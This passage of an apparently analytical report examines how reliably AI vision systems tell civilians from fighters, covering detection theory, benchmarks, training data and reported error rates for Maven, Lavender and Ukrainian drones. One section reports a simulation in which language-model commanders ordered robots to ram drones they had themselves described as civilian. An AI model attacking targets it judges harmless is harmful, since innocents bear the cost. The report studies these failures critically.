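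If the data can come from any distribution, detection is learnable only for a trivial set of rules. The proof uses cases in which familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose a rifle and a toy can produce the same small picture, but the training data include only the rifle. The best rule is to accept all such pictures as familiar where one in a hundred shows a toy, but to flag them all where ninety in a hundred do. The training data are the same in both places, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

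A second theorem covers data that do not overlap at all. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available rules would flag it.
- The rules can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a boundary they can draw between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the last condition. Under the theory, ordinary fully connected networks can learn without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that requirement, but the number of possible colour images of 640 by 640 pixels has almost three million digits. The guarantee therefore offers little assurance for the amount of data a developer could collect.

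These theorems rule out a check that works for everything, but Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned in more restricted settings, including images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that the existing theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, under which the amount of training data needed may vary from one situation to another, and several of the negative results become positive. This improves the outlook for objects that differ visibly from rifles, but it cannot help with a toy whose picture is identical to a rifle's.

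### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

The results for whole images fit the theory. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a check built on CLIP, the type of model used in the military vehicle tests. The table shows the check's results for two collections of familiar classes.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar pictures | Share wrongly accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near: similar objects from other classes | 60.9% | 84.2% |
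| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far: surface textures | 18.2% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Near: photographs from CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Far: handwritten digits | 0.01% | 99.97% |

A system based on a language model that can process images also did well on pictures far from its training data. The best version in *Vision Also You Need* (2026) wrongly accepted only 4.3 per cent of them on average. Published checks can therefore work very well on such inputs, at least when they are everyday photographs. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which tested such models on 3.1 million industrial images, concluded that CLIP and similar models inevitably fail on specialised data outside their training. Thermal pictures from a drone could well be such data.

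Some reported gains also come from the way researchers test. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted checks on a few collections of unfamiliar pictures. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a check that used the network's features reached an average AUROC of 94.5 per cent on other pictures from the same unfamiliar collections. On collections left out of the fitting, it reached 74.7 per cent, which was worse than the 80.8 per cent of a check fitted without unfamiliar pictures. The fitted check had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the drop was smaller, from 98.9 to 91.7 per cent. A developer who fits a check on one set of toy guns and tests it on more photographs from the same set could similarly overestimate how well it detects unfamiliar objects.

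Object detection is harder because the software must first find the unfamiliar object. Checks for unfamiliar objects run only on boxes the detector has drawn, so they cannot flag an object without a box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) noticed that the standard benchmark ignored such objects. In one of the benchmark's test sets, the detector drew no boxes on up to 59 per cent of the pictures, and these pictures did not affect the reported figures.

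Researchers built a new benchmark with labels for the unfamiliar objects and used it to test checks for such objects on several types of detector, including YOLOv8. One set of models was trained on 20 everyday classes, including dogs, horses and televisions. The near unknowns, which resembled the known classes, included foxes, zebras and laptops. On average, the checks correctly identified only about 14 per cent of these as unknown. Models trained on street scenes were shown the objects least like their training classes. Checks based on scores identified about 3 per cent of those objects as unknown, and checks based on features about 9 per cent.

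Near objects were therefore easier to identify as unknown than distant ones, the opposite of the result for whole images. Montoya and colleagues suggest that a detector is more likely to draw a box around something that resembles its familiar classes. But the detectors also mistook near objects for familiar ones more often, and mostly ignored distant ones. Being ignored is usually safer for a civilian than being misidentified, so the toy gun, a near object, is again in the more dangerous group. None of these benchmarks used military pictures, so they are a better guide to the pattern of failures than to the rates to expect in a war.

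### What 560 flags contain

A check's usefulness also depends on how rare unfamiliar cases are. In the earlier estimate, 80 of 10,000 people were in situations absent from the training data. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation absent from training | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Situation present in training | 496 | 9,424 | 9,920 |
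| Total | 560 | 9,440 | 10,000 |

Only 64 of the 560 flags are right, or about one in nine. The check wrongly flags just 5 per cent of people in familiar situations, but they outnumber people in unfamiliar situations by 124 to 1. Someone would have to review one person in 18, and these figures don't show how well reviewers do this when most flags are false. A stricter threshold could cut the false flags to 1 per cent of people in familiar situations, or 99 people, but the check would then catch fewer of the 80 people in unfamiliar ones.

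An 80 per cent catch rate is also optimistic for toy guns. The CLIP check in the table above, which likewise flagged 5 per cent of familiar pictures, caught 82 per cent of the textures but only 39 per cent of the near objects. If all 80 people were carrying objects as hard to detect as the near objects, the check would flag 31 of them and miss 49.

A flag means only that a case is unfamiliar. The model may have classified many of the 64 flagged cases correctly and some of the 9,424 unflagged cases incorrectly. The check also does not protect the farmer with a real rifle. Many training pictures may show men like him, so the check may not flag him, and the mistake that endangers him happens after the software has labelled him correctly.

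With a decision-support system, a person can examine the flagged cases. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link can only respond to a flag by not attacking. False flags would then prevent it from attacking some targets, which may be acceptable in a city. But it would still act on the model's label for the 16 or 49 people the check missed.

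## Do more data, synthetic images or larger models close the gap?

A check for unfamiliar objects would miss many toy guns, so developers also try to cover more objects in training. They can collect images from the war, generate synthetic ones, or start from a large model already trained on images and text from the internet.

### Pictures from the war

To update a detector, developers run it on new footage, have people correct its boxes, and train it further on the corrected pictures. They usually mix in old pictures too, because a model can lose what it learned earlier, as two of the detectors tested on military footage did.

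Maven's models needed such an update in 2022, when they failed on snow and wrecked tanks in Ukraine. Bateman and Manson report that the Americans called Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight. The models then "started to find things", and Ukrainian strikes sometimes followed American detections within seconds. Conditions were favourable because the column on the road to Kyiv supplied many examples of one kind of large object, and an analyst could see at a glance whether a box was around a tank. It is much harder to check whether a man with a rifle in a city is a fighter, so errors about him are harder to correct.

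Ukraine has since built a far larger collection. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. In March 2026, Ukraine announced that allies could train models on its data, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain became the platform's first foreign partner under an agreement of 24 August.

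A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, explains that the companies will work inside a secure system and can't download the pictures, which the Ukrainians anonymise and release after a delay. The delay protects soldiers who are still fighting, but foreign models therefore learn from a slightly older stage of the war.

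The ministry says that a detector trained on this collection finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, in more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. That figure is recall, so the detector misses three targets in ten. The ministry doesn't give precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. To find 70 of 100 targets, the detector could have drawn 100 boxes, 30 of them wrong, or 1,000 boxes, 930 of them wrong.

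Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, an article about a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, describes a larger improvement. Ukrainian developers retrained public models on combat data, and drones that steered themselves over the last 100 to 1,000 metres hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, up from 10 to 20 per cent. Bondar attributes this to the drones no longer needing constant manual control and a stable radio link. A drone can follow whatever it has locked on to without being able to tell a fighter from a civilian, so the gain is weak evidence of better identification.

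### Many tanks, few people queuing for water

The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the objects in its collection, but mentions no class for civilians. Drone crews filmed most of this footage while looking for the enemy or attacking, in places that many civilians had left. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions pictures of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid a drone.

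Such footage could even teach a model to mistake civilians for soldiers. If nearly everyone who jumps away from a drone in the training pictures is a soldier, the model can lower its loss by treating the jump as a sign of a soldier, even though civilians jump away from drones too. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) summarises a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that bias could make civilians look like threats or leave them undetected. Footage with hardly any civilians could produce both errors.

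A large collection of footage can still lack cases that occur in a city. If 5 million frames showed 5 million people chosen at random from the city, there would be a 99 per cent chance of including a case that applies to one person in a million. But suppose that children with toy guns are one in 100,000 people in the city and appear in one in 100 million frames from the front line. Then 5 million frames from the front line would contain, on average, 0.05 frames of such children. Doubling that footage would raise the average to 0.1, whereas an afternoon of filming near a school might produce hundreds of these frames.

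Armies could film their own towns in this way, and the pictures would show civilians from the right height and angle. But the people filmed would be at peace, so none of them would be dragging a wounded neighbour on a door or wearing a dead soldier's coat.

### Rendering a street

Synthetic images can show scenes that nobody has filmed. In *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for UNIDIR, Deng (2023) defines synthetic data as computer-generated data, often made to reproduce the properties of a real collection. Such data can also come from existing knowledge alone, as in Deng's example of a program that uses physics to work out how dice of different weights would fall.

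A renderer makes pictures from this kind of knowledge. A designer places three-dimensional models of a child, a toy gun and some buildings in a virtual street, then positions the sun and the camera. The program calculates how much light of each colour would reach each pixel. It also records which object each pixel belongs to, so it can box and label each object correctly without a person's help. Automatic labelling is an advantage for armed forces. In a 2020 survey that Deng cites, only 13 per cent of active-duty US personnel said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

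Rendering also makes the number of combinations manageable. At one second per picture, a single computer could render all 720,000 combinations from the earlier example in just over eight days.

The other method is to have a neural network produce the pictures. After learning from real photographs, the network can make new pictures from a description or alter existing ones. The results can look more natural than a rendered scene, but they may not match what the designer asked for, so somebody has to check the labels. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, needed pictures of animals with one extra leg. They started from a list of 100 well-known animals, had an image generator add the leg, and discarded poor results by hand, which left usable pictures of 91 animals. Checking half a million pictures this way would bring back much of the labelling work that synthetic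 data is supposed to save.

### From simulated pictures to real ones

Rendered images of a street differ from real footage in many small ways, such as cleaner edges, repeated wall textures, and no dust on the lens. People hardly notice these differences, but a network can use them to classify images. If every toy gun image in the training data is rendered and most rifle images are real photographs, the network can separate the two by picture quality, and it will then classify a real photograph of a toy gun as a rifle. Developers reduce this risk by rendering both classes, mixing in real pictures, and randomly varying textures and lighting so that no rendering flaw is associated with one label.

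Testing on real pictures is the only way to find out whether this has worked, and the night-vision and fog tests by Shuvo and colleagues used simulated ones.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) measures how far training on simple artificial pictures carries over to more realistic ones. The study took two models that answer questions about images and trained them further on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, with varying numbers of legs. It then tested them on the more realistic animals with extra legs from Vo and colleagues. Before the extra training, neither model had counted the legs correctly on any of these animals. Afterwards, they were right for 22 to 35 per cent, depending on the model and the training method.

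So a model can learn something even from crude drawings and apply it to much more realistic pictures. But the gains on the other subjects in the same test were smaller and less consistent, and the researchers concluded that the benefit did not generalise beyond animals. The models seem to have learned to count legs rather than to look carefully at anything unusual. If the same holds for weapons, training on rendered images of toy rifles would help a model recognise toy rifles but do little for crutches. The comparison is loose, because both models were small, the task was counting, and the test pictures of animals came from an image generator.

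Designers also decide how often each case appears in the synthetic images. If half of the short dark lines they render are toys, the network's scores for "armed" will be too high in a district where most such lines are toys, and designers can't learn from the renderer which district the drone will fly over.

Synthetic images are limited mainly by what their designers can imagine. A program that places objects at random can produce combinations nobody thought of, such as a broom on a staircase at dusk, but only from the objects in its library. In a winter siege, people might pull firewood on a sledge made from a car bonnet, and no renderer would show this until someone had seen or guessed it. Deng concluded in 2023 that synthetic data are "not a silver bullet" and that their use in international security was still mostly experimental.

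### Describing a target in words

General-purpose vision-language models depend less on a designer's list of categories, because they learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with ordinary text. The internet already has plenty of photographs of toy guns, carnival costumes and crutches, so armies did not have to collect them.

CLIP, the family of models in the tests with military vehicles, has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other pictures' captions. To classify a new picture, the user writes several descriptions. The software measures how similar each description is to the picture, multiplies the similarities by a fixed number, often about 100, and applies softmax.

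Suppose the picture shows a child with a toy gun. The table gives invented similarities and the resulting scores, first with two descriptions and then with three.

| Description | Similarity | Score with two descriptions | Score with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a man with a rifle" | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| "a person with empty hands" | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "a child with a toy gun" | 0.31 | | 0.88 |

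Adding the third description takes a few seconds and no training, while a detector with a fixed label set would need new pictures and labels. But somebody has to think of toy guns, because the scores always add up to 1 across the descriptions supplied. Without the third description, the model labels the image as a man with a rifle with 95 per cent confidence.

Other vision-language models don't need even a list of possible answers. They convert the picture into a form that a language model can process along with a written question, and they generate an answer in free text. If the question is what a person is holding, such a model can output "a plastic toy rifle" even if nobody listed toys.

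Neither type can recover details that the camera did not record, and the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested still needed training on military images.

### Answers that follow the usual case

A model that has learned what the world usually looks like may give the usual answer when the picture shows something else. Vo and colleagues tested this with five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1. All five named and counted everything correctly in unaltered pictures. They then showed the models altered ones, such as a five-legged dog or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?". On average, the models counted correctly in 17 per cent of cases, and in only 1 per cent for birds with a third leg. About 76 per cent of all answers matched the usual case.

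Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the surroundings had pulled the models towards the usual answer. In another part of the test, which required no knowledge of the world, the researchers drew grids in which every cell except one followed a pattern, and asked what was in the odd cell. The models often answered as if it followed the pattern too. A street in which nine armed men surround one man with a crutch is a similar problem, although the researchers did not test the models on such a picture.

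Newer models do better on tests of this kind but still fall far short of people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, an image generator had changed the number of one feature, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. The table shows the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions with four options.

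| | Usual pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The figures for people overstate how well one person would do, because 25 people judged each picture and only the majority's answer counted. However, they had just a few seconds per picture. In 77 per cent of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number instead of the number shown, which an inability to count would not explain.

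Models were worse at detecting a missing feature than an added one. They gave the usual answer for about two thirds of the pictures with a feature removed, and for 22 to 36 per cent of those with one added. If this pattern holds for wounded people and tanks without turrets, it matters for recognising them.

In most model families, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures, but the two commercial models did worse than the best downloadable ones. Warning the models that some pictures might be altered raised their average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering added an average of 3.8 points. The researchers had switched this reasoning off in the main test, so its results understate what the models can do, but apparently not by much.

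Accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 saw each altered picture alongside the original. It correctly answered 86 per cent of the questions about industrial pictures, 65 per cent of those about whether an object was present, and 27 per cent of those about numbers. Without the originals, its accuracy was about 8 points lower on average. An operator's software could supply a reference picture, but only if it had one of the same scene from before the change.

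A five-legged dog contradicts almost everything a model has learned about dogs, but toy guns are common, so these tests probably exaggerate how hard it is to identify a child playing with one in an ordinary street. They apply more closely to a child playing beside a burnt-out tank, where a long object in someone's hands is usually a rifle. A model that has learned that children hold toys may also make the opposite error and miss a boy with a real weapon.

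### A simulated commander and the civilian drone

In a targeting system, the model's answer leads to an action. Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026) tested both steps together in a computer game in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each commanded four robots that defended an area against one to four unidentified contacts. Each contact had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian drone. The program redrew the contacts until at least one was hostile.

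Every three or five simulated seconds, the model received the positions and speeds of the contacts its robots had detected, with a picture of each. It then sent each robot a command to guard, scout, ram a contact, or work with another robot to capture one. The instructions warned that the civilian drone was "the hard case" and told the model to look closely at colour, markings and build. Each model played 80 games.

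The models sent a robot after a bird at most once in all 240 games. They sent one after civilian drones far more often, with totals ranging from dozens to more than a hundred per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most such orders, 134, but stopped fewer hostile drones than the others.

If the games were spread evenly over one to four contacts, the draw would have produced only about 25 civilian drones in 80 games, so many of the 134 orders must have sent robots after the same drones again. Acharya and colleagues don't report how often the model left a civilian drone alone, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

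The models had to justify each order in a sentence, and some of these sentences suggest that recognition was only part of the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 described a quadcopter with civilian markings, then sent a robot to ram it to "resolve the ambiguity". Another time, it called a drone harmless and ordered two robots to capture it. GPT-5 Nano justified one attack on a civilian drone only by how close it was. Such explanations don't necessarily show how a model reached its decision, but if they are roughly right, a better camera would not have saved those drones, just as it would not save the farmer with his rifle. Different rules might have produced more restraint, since the game awarded points for ramming and capturing and had no stated penalty for hitting a civilian, other than the wasted effort.

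Acharya and colleagues describe their simulation as deliberately simple and don't claim that it represents real robots. It used a flat plane and perfect sensors, and a contact appeared as the same clear image at any distance or angle. There were only three pictures of civilian drones, so the results depend heavily on them. All the models were small, fast versions, and the civilians were machines rather than people. The experiment can't show how a stronger model would do over a real city, but it does show that models can pick out a harmless object with a distinctive outline and still attack one that resembles a target. The checks for unfamiliar objects had the same weakness.

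### Is the gap getting smaller?

The best argument for progress is that developers can correct an error soon after it is discovered. Suppose an army learns that its detector classes crutches as rifles. Its developers can add a written description the same afternoon, render crutches in thousands of poses within days, and film real ones soon afterwards. Dawes worried that every copy of a model would make the same mistake, but developers can also send one correction to every weapon at once, whereas human soldiers would need training one by one. Larger models may also recognise many objects before any army has had trouble with them.

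All of this depends on somebody discovering the error. Soldiers notice quickly when a detector misses tanks, because those tanks fire on them. When a detector mistakes a civilian for a fighter and a drone kills him, the unit may record a dead fighter. If developers use those records to label the footage, the next model learns the mistake as a correct example. Nothing indicates that Ukraine labels its footage this way, but any army that uses its strikes as training data runs this risk, and collecting more of the same data increases it.

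The gap is therefore probably shrinking for military vehicles, which armies film constantly and whose appearance developers can check. There is much less reason to think it is shrinking for civilians who behave unusually among fighters. Such civilians seldom appear in combat footage, and recent general-purpose models still tend to give the usual answer when the picture shows something else.

More accurate detectors may not reduce the number of people misidentified, because armies may also use them more widely. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the aim of putting computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as quickly as possible. If developers halve a detector's error rate and armies use it to observe ten times as many people, it will make five times as many errors.

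## How often do these systems misidentify people and objects?

The number of people a system misidentifies depends on how many it observes and how often it is wrong. In a city at war, the most important figure would be the share of civilians the system classes as fighters. No independent measurement of that share appears to be public for any system in use. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that lawyers who study such software generally have difficulty finding reliable, detailed accounts of it.

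The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has formal criteria for evaluating models and has accredited two of them, one from Maven. It has presumably measured their error rates, but outsiders can't learn the rates from the accreditation alone. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told Defense One (2025) that latency, the time between an object's appearance and its detection, had fallen by 80 per cent. He credited better models, among other things, but a system can become that much faster without making fewer mistakes.

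The figures that have come out concern other tasks. The table puts the best documented ones at the top.

| System | Figure | Task | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight families of general-purpose detectors | Best average precision 29.3% | People and vehicles in military footage | Published test by researchers, 2026 |
| Maven | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts | Objects | US military data, reported in 2024 |
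| US Air Force prototype | About 25% correct | Missiles seen from a new angle | A general's account, 2021 |
| Maven | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Objects, some time after 2022 | A journalist's book, 2026 |
| Lavender (Israel) | About 10% of marked people wrongly marked | Suspected militants, from personal data | Unnamed sources, 2024 |
| Ukrainian drones | Fewer than half of targets found | Camouflaged targets | A developer's statement, 2026 |
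| Maven | More than half of detections wrong | Objects in Somalia, from 2017 | A journalist's book, 2026 |

The methods for the test in the first row are public, but the researchers didn't test a fielded system. Lavender's figure is the only one about telling fighters from civilians, and Lavender did not use images.

### Maven from Somalia to Iran

In the field, Maven's first models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. They were civilian models that the team had adapted to war. Manson said in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, a Texas Public Radio interview broadcast in March 2026, that before this adaptation they could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit.

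In Somalia, the software made wrong detections. It also assessed each video frame separately, so a detection box could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that this flicker distracted the analysts and that the software remained unreliable for years.

Error rates are ambiguous when the software detects something in some video frames but not others. If a man is in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and the software draws a box around him in 180 of the 300 frames, its detection rate is 60 per cent counting by frames but 100 per cent counting by people. If it also draws a box around a bush in three of those frames, it is wrong about the bush in only 1 per cent of frames, but the analyst has still seen a false alarm.

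The successes on record are mostly single cases. Just before one planned US drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had been walking into view for 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Such a quick detection could save a civilian, but judging Maven's accuracy also requires a count of its false detections in the same footage, because a detector that flagged every bush would have found the shepherd too.

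The most widely quoted figures come from US military tests. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives Maven a success rate of about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times traces the same figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Both accounts are second-hand, and the figures concern objects, so they don't measure how often Maven would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

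An overall accuracy rate depends heavily on the mix of test pictures. If Maven was right 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions, and a quarter of the pictures showed such conditions, it must have been right 70 per cent of the time in the rest to reach 60 per cent overall. If half of the pictures showed bad conditions, the figure for the rest must have been 90 per cent. A mediocre system tested mostly in sunshine can therefore get the same result as a good one tested mostly in fog.

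*Point, click, destroy* gives a later figure that is more useful because it is a direct count of false alarms. It reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after the Americans had begun using it in Ukraine. At that rate, scanning a city of 100 square kilometres once would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. If the city also contained 2,000 real targets and the software found them all, two thirds of its detections would be correct. If only 50 targets were left and it found them all, fewer than one detection in twenty would be correct.

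It is unclear what these ten errors involved, though it may have been mostly trucks and farm machines rather than people. A city has more objects per square kilometre than open country, so it would probably have more errors. The figure of ten errors comes from Manson's research, as do the story of the shepherd and the figure from Somalia.

More recent accounts report output. CSIS describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also says the system has improved dramatically since. This is strong evidence that fewer people can now process as many targets, but targets per person would rise just as much if some of the targets were wrong.

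Even a low error rate matters at the speed these systems work. An official quoted in *Point, click, destroy* claimed that language models had made it possible to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. If one in a hundred were wrong, that would be 50 a day. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House claimed that all of them were legitimate, while critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths, but neither claim is a measured error rate.

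Even a complete list of wrongly chosen targets would not give the software's error rate. Some of the mistakes have other causes, such as the outdated records that former officials blame for the bombing of a school in Minab. The list would also leave out software errors that never led to a strike because an analyst rejected them.

### Missed targets in Ukraine

In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. His estimate describes recall, the share of real targets the software detects, so it doesn't show how often the software mistakes civilians for targets.

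His estimate and the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure of 70 per cent for its own detector could both be right, even for the same detector, because recall depends on which targets people have counted. For example, an area might contain 100 vehicles, 40 of them so well hidden that both the detector and the people labelling the footage miss them. If the detector finds 42 of the other 60, its recall is 70 per cent for the labelled vehicles but 42 per cent for all 100.

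Low recall can still endanger civilians indirectly. If an army lowers the score threshold to find more of the hidden vehicles, the detector will also mistake more sheds, haystacks and civilian vans under tarpaulins for targets.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays a ministry claim that the drones' software can tell real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat. Software that can reject a dummy tank may also reject some civilian lookalikes, but the claim comes without an error rate. The same clues may not work for people. A tank with a warm engine looks very different from a dummy in a thermal image, but an unfired rifle may be no warmer than a toy gun.

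Matviyuk does not trust the software to protect civilians and said that an operator always orders the final strike for that reason. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also leaves this decision to a person. Matviyuk was more confident about automatic targeting in large offensives against targets without camouflage.

### Lavender used personal data

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Its errors are relevant here because it had to infer from indirect signs whether someone was a fighter, although it used personal data and so could not have mistaken a toy for a gun. Wolf warns that the facts of the report are in dispute and uses Lavender only as an illustration.

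The system reportedly learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone rated above a threshold became a possible target.

According to media reports, the features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Wolf calls these proxy features. They are signs that someone may be a fighter, but they don't make that person a lawful target, whereas transporting ammunition for an armed group might. A single proxy feature can be weak evidence, but a combination is much stronger. In Wolf's invented example, a person with all ten of a system's features has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. With nine, the chance is 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing.

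War can make such features useless. Suppose that 60 per cent of militants and 2 per cent of civilians change address often in peacetime, making frequent moves 30 times as common among militants. If bombing then drives 80 per cent of civilians from their homes, and 90 per cent of militants move too, the difference almost disappears. The training data would then be out of date, as Maven's pictures were, and a system that still gave frequent moves their peacetime weight would raise the ratings of hundreds of thousands of displaced people.

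+972 Magazine reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Intelligence staff had reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true error rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent.

A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. They had to judge each person from intelligence records, which may have contained the same mistakes as Lavender's data. A link to Hamas doesn't make someone a fighter, since Hamas governed Gaza and employed civil servants. If the staff counted people with only civilian links to Hamas as correct, the share of civilians among the people marked was higher than 10 per cent.

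The figure also doesn't cover the steps after a person was put on the target list. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people on the list and alerted operators when they reached home, and an attack followed. Wolf treats identifying and locating a person as a separate stage with its own errors. For example, the owner's brother may be carrying the phone. If Lavender was right about 90 per cent of people, the tracking was right 90 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error were independent, only 81 per cent of attacks would be aimed at a militant who was really there. Neither error rate would include relatives and neighbours killed in an attack on a correctly identified militant.

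Before adding someone marked by Lavender to the target list, operators reportedly checked only that the person was male. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes a +972 Magazine source who spent about 20 seconds on each target. This check catches a mistake only if the person wrongly marked is a woman. Lavender was trained on data about known operatives, apparently all men, so it may have given few women high ratings, and most of its errors would then have passed the check.

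The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its information systems as tools for analysts. According to Wolf, Israel also argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without such software. If that is true, an error rate for Lavender alone overstates the share of wrong attacks, because later checks would remove some of the errors. To judge this argument, outsiders would need to know how many of Lavender's proposals those checks rejected.

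Any such error rate applies to one threshold. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 per cent of people who show every feature it looks for are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If there are 1,000 fighters, the system marks 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose a lower threshold lets it mark 800 fighters, but only 90 per cent of the people it marks are fighters, so it also marks about 89 civilians. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, but 84 of the 384 people added by the lower threshold, or 22 per cent, are civilians. A commander who looks only at the overall rate will underestimate the risk of lowering the threshold further.

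### From an error rate to a number of people

Lavender's 10 per cent error rate was a share of the people it marked, not of all civilians. If a system marks 30,000 of 2.33 million people and 10 per cent of those marks are wrong, it has wrongly marked 3,000 people, or about 0.13 per cent of the civilian population. Legal writing often calls both shares the "rate of false positives", and Wolf uses the term in both senses. In this report, the share of marked people who were wrongly marked is 100 per cent minus precision, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly reports as targets.

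How far the two diverge depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone the system observes. Take a district with 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. A system with a recall of 90 per cent correctly reports 90 of the fighters. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also reports 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Only 90 of its 585 reports are correct, a precision of 15 per cent. The general formula is:

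$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people, with recall fixed at 90 per cent.

| Fighters | False-positive rate | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
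| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

When the same system identifies someone as a fighter, it is right 95 per cent of the time if half of the people are fighters, but only 15 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is. Its ability to tell fighters from civilians is the same in both cases. More of its identifications are wrong in the second case because civilians far outnumber fighters, just as familiar situations outnumbered unfamiliar ones in the example of the 560 flags.

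A developer who tests with equal numbers of fighters and civilians will measure the 95 per cent in the table's first row. Bo warns that accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to new circumstances. The table shows that precision can fall sharply even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. In practice, both would probably get worse too, since the success rate of Maven's models fell by more than half when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

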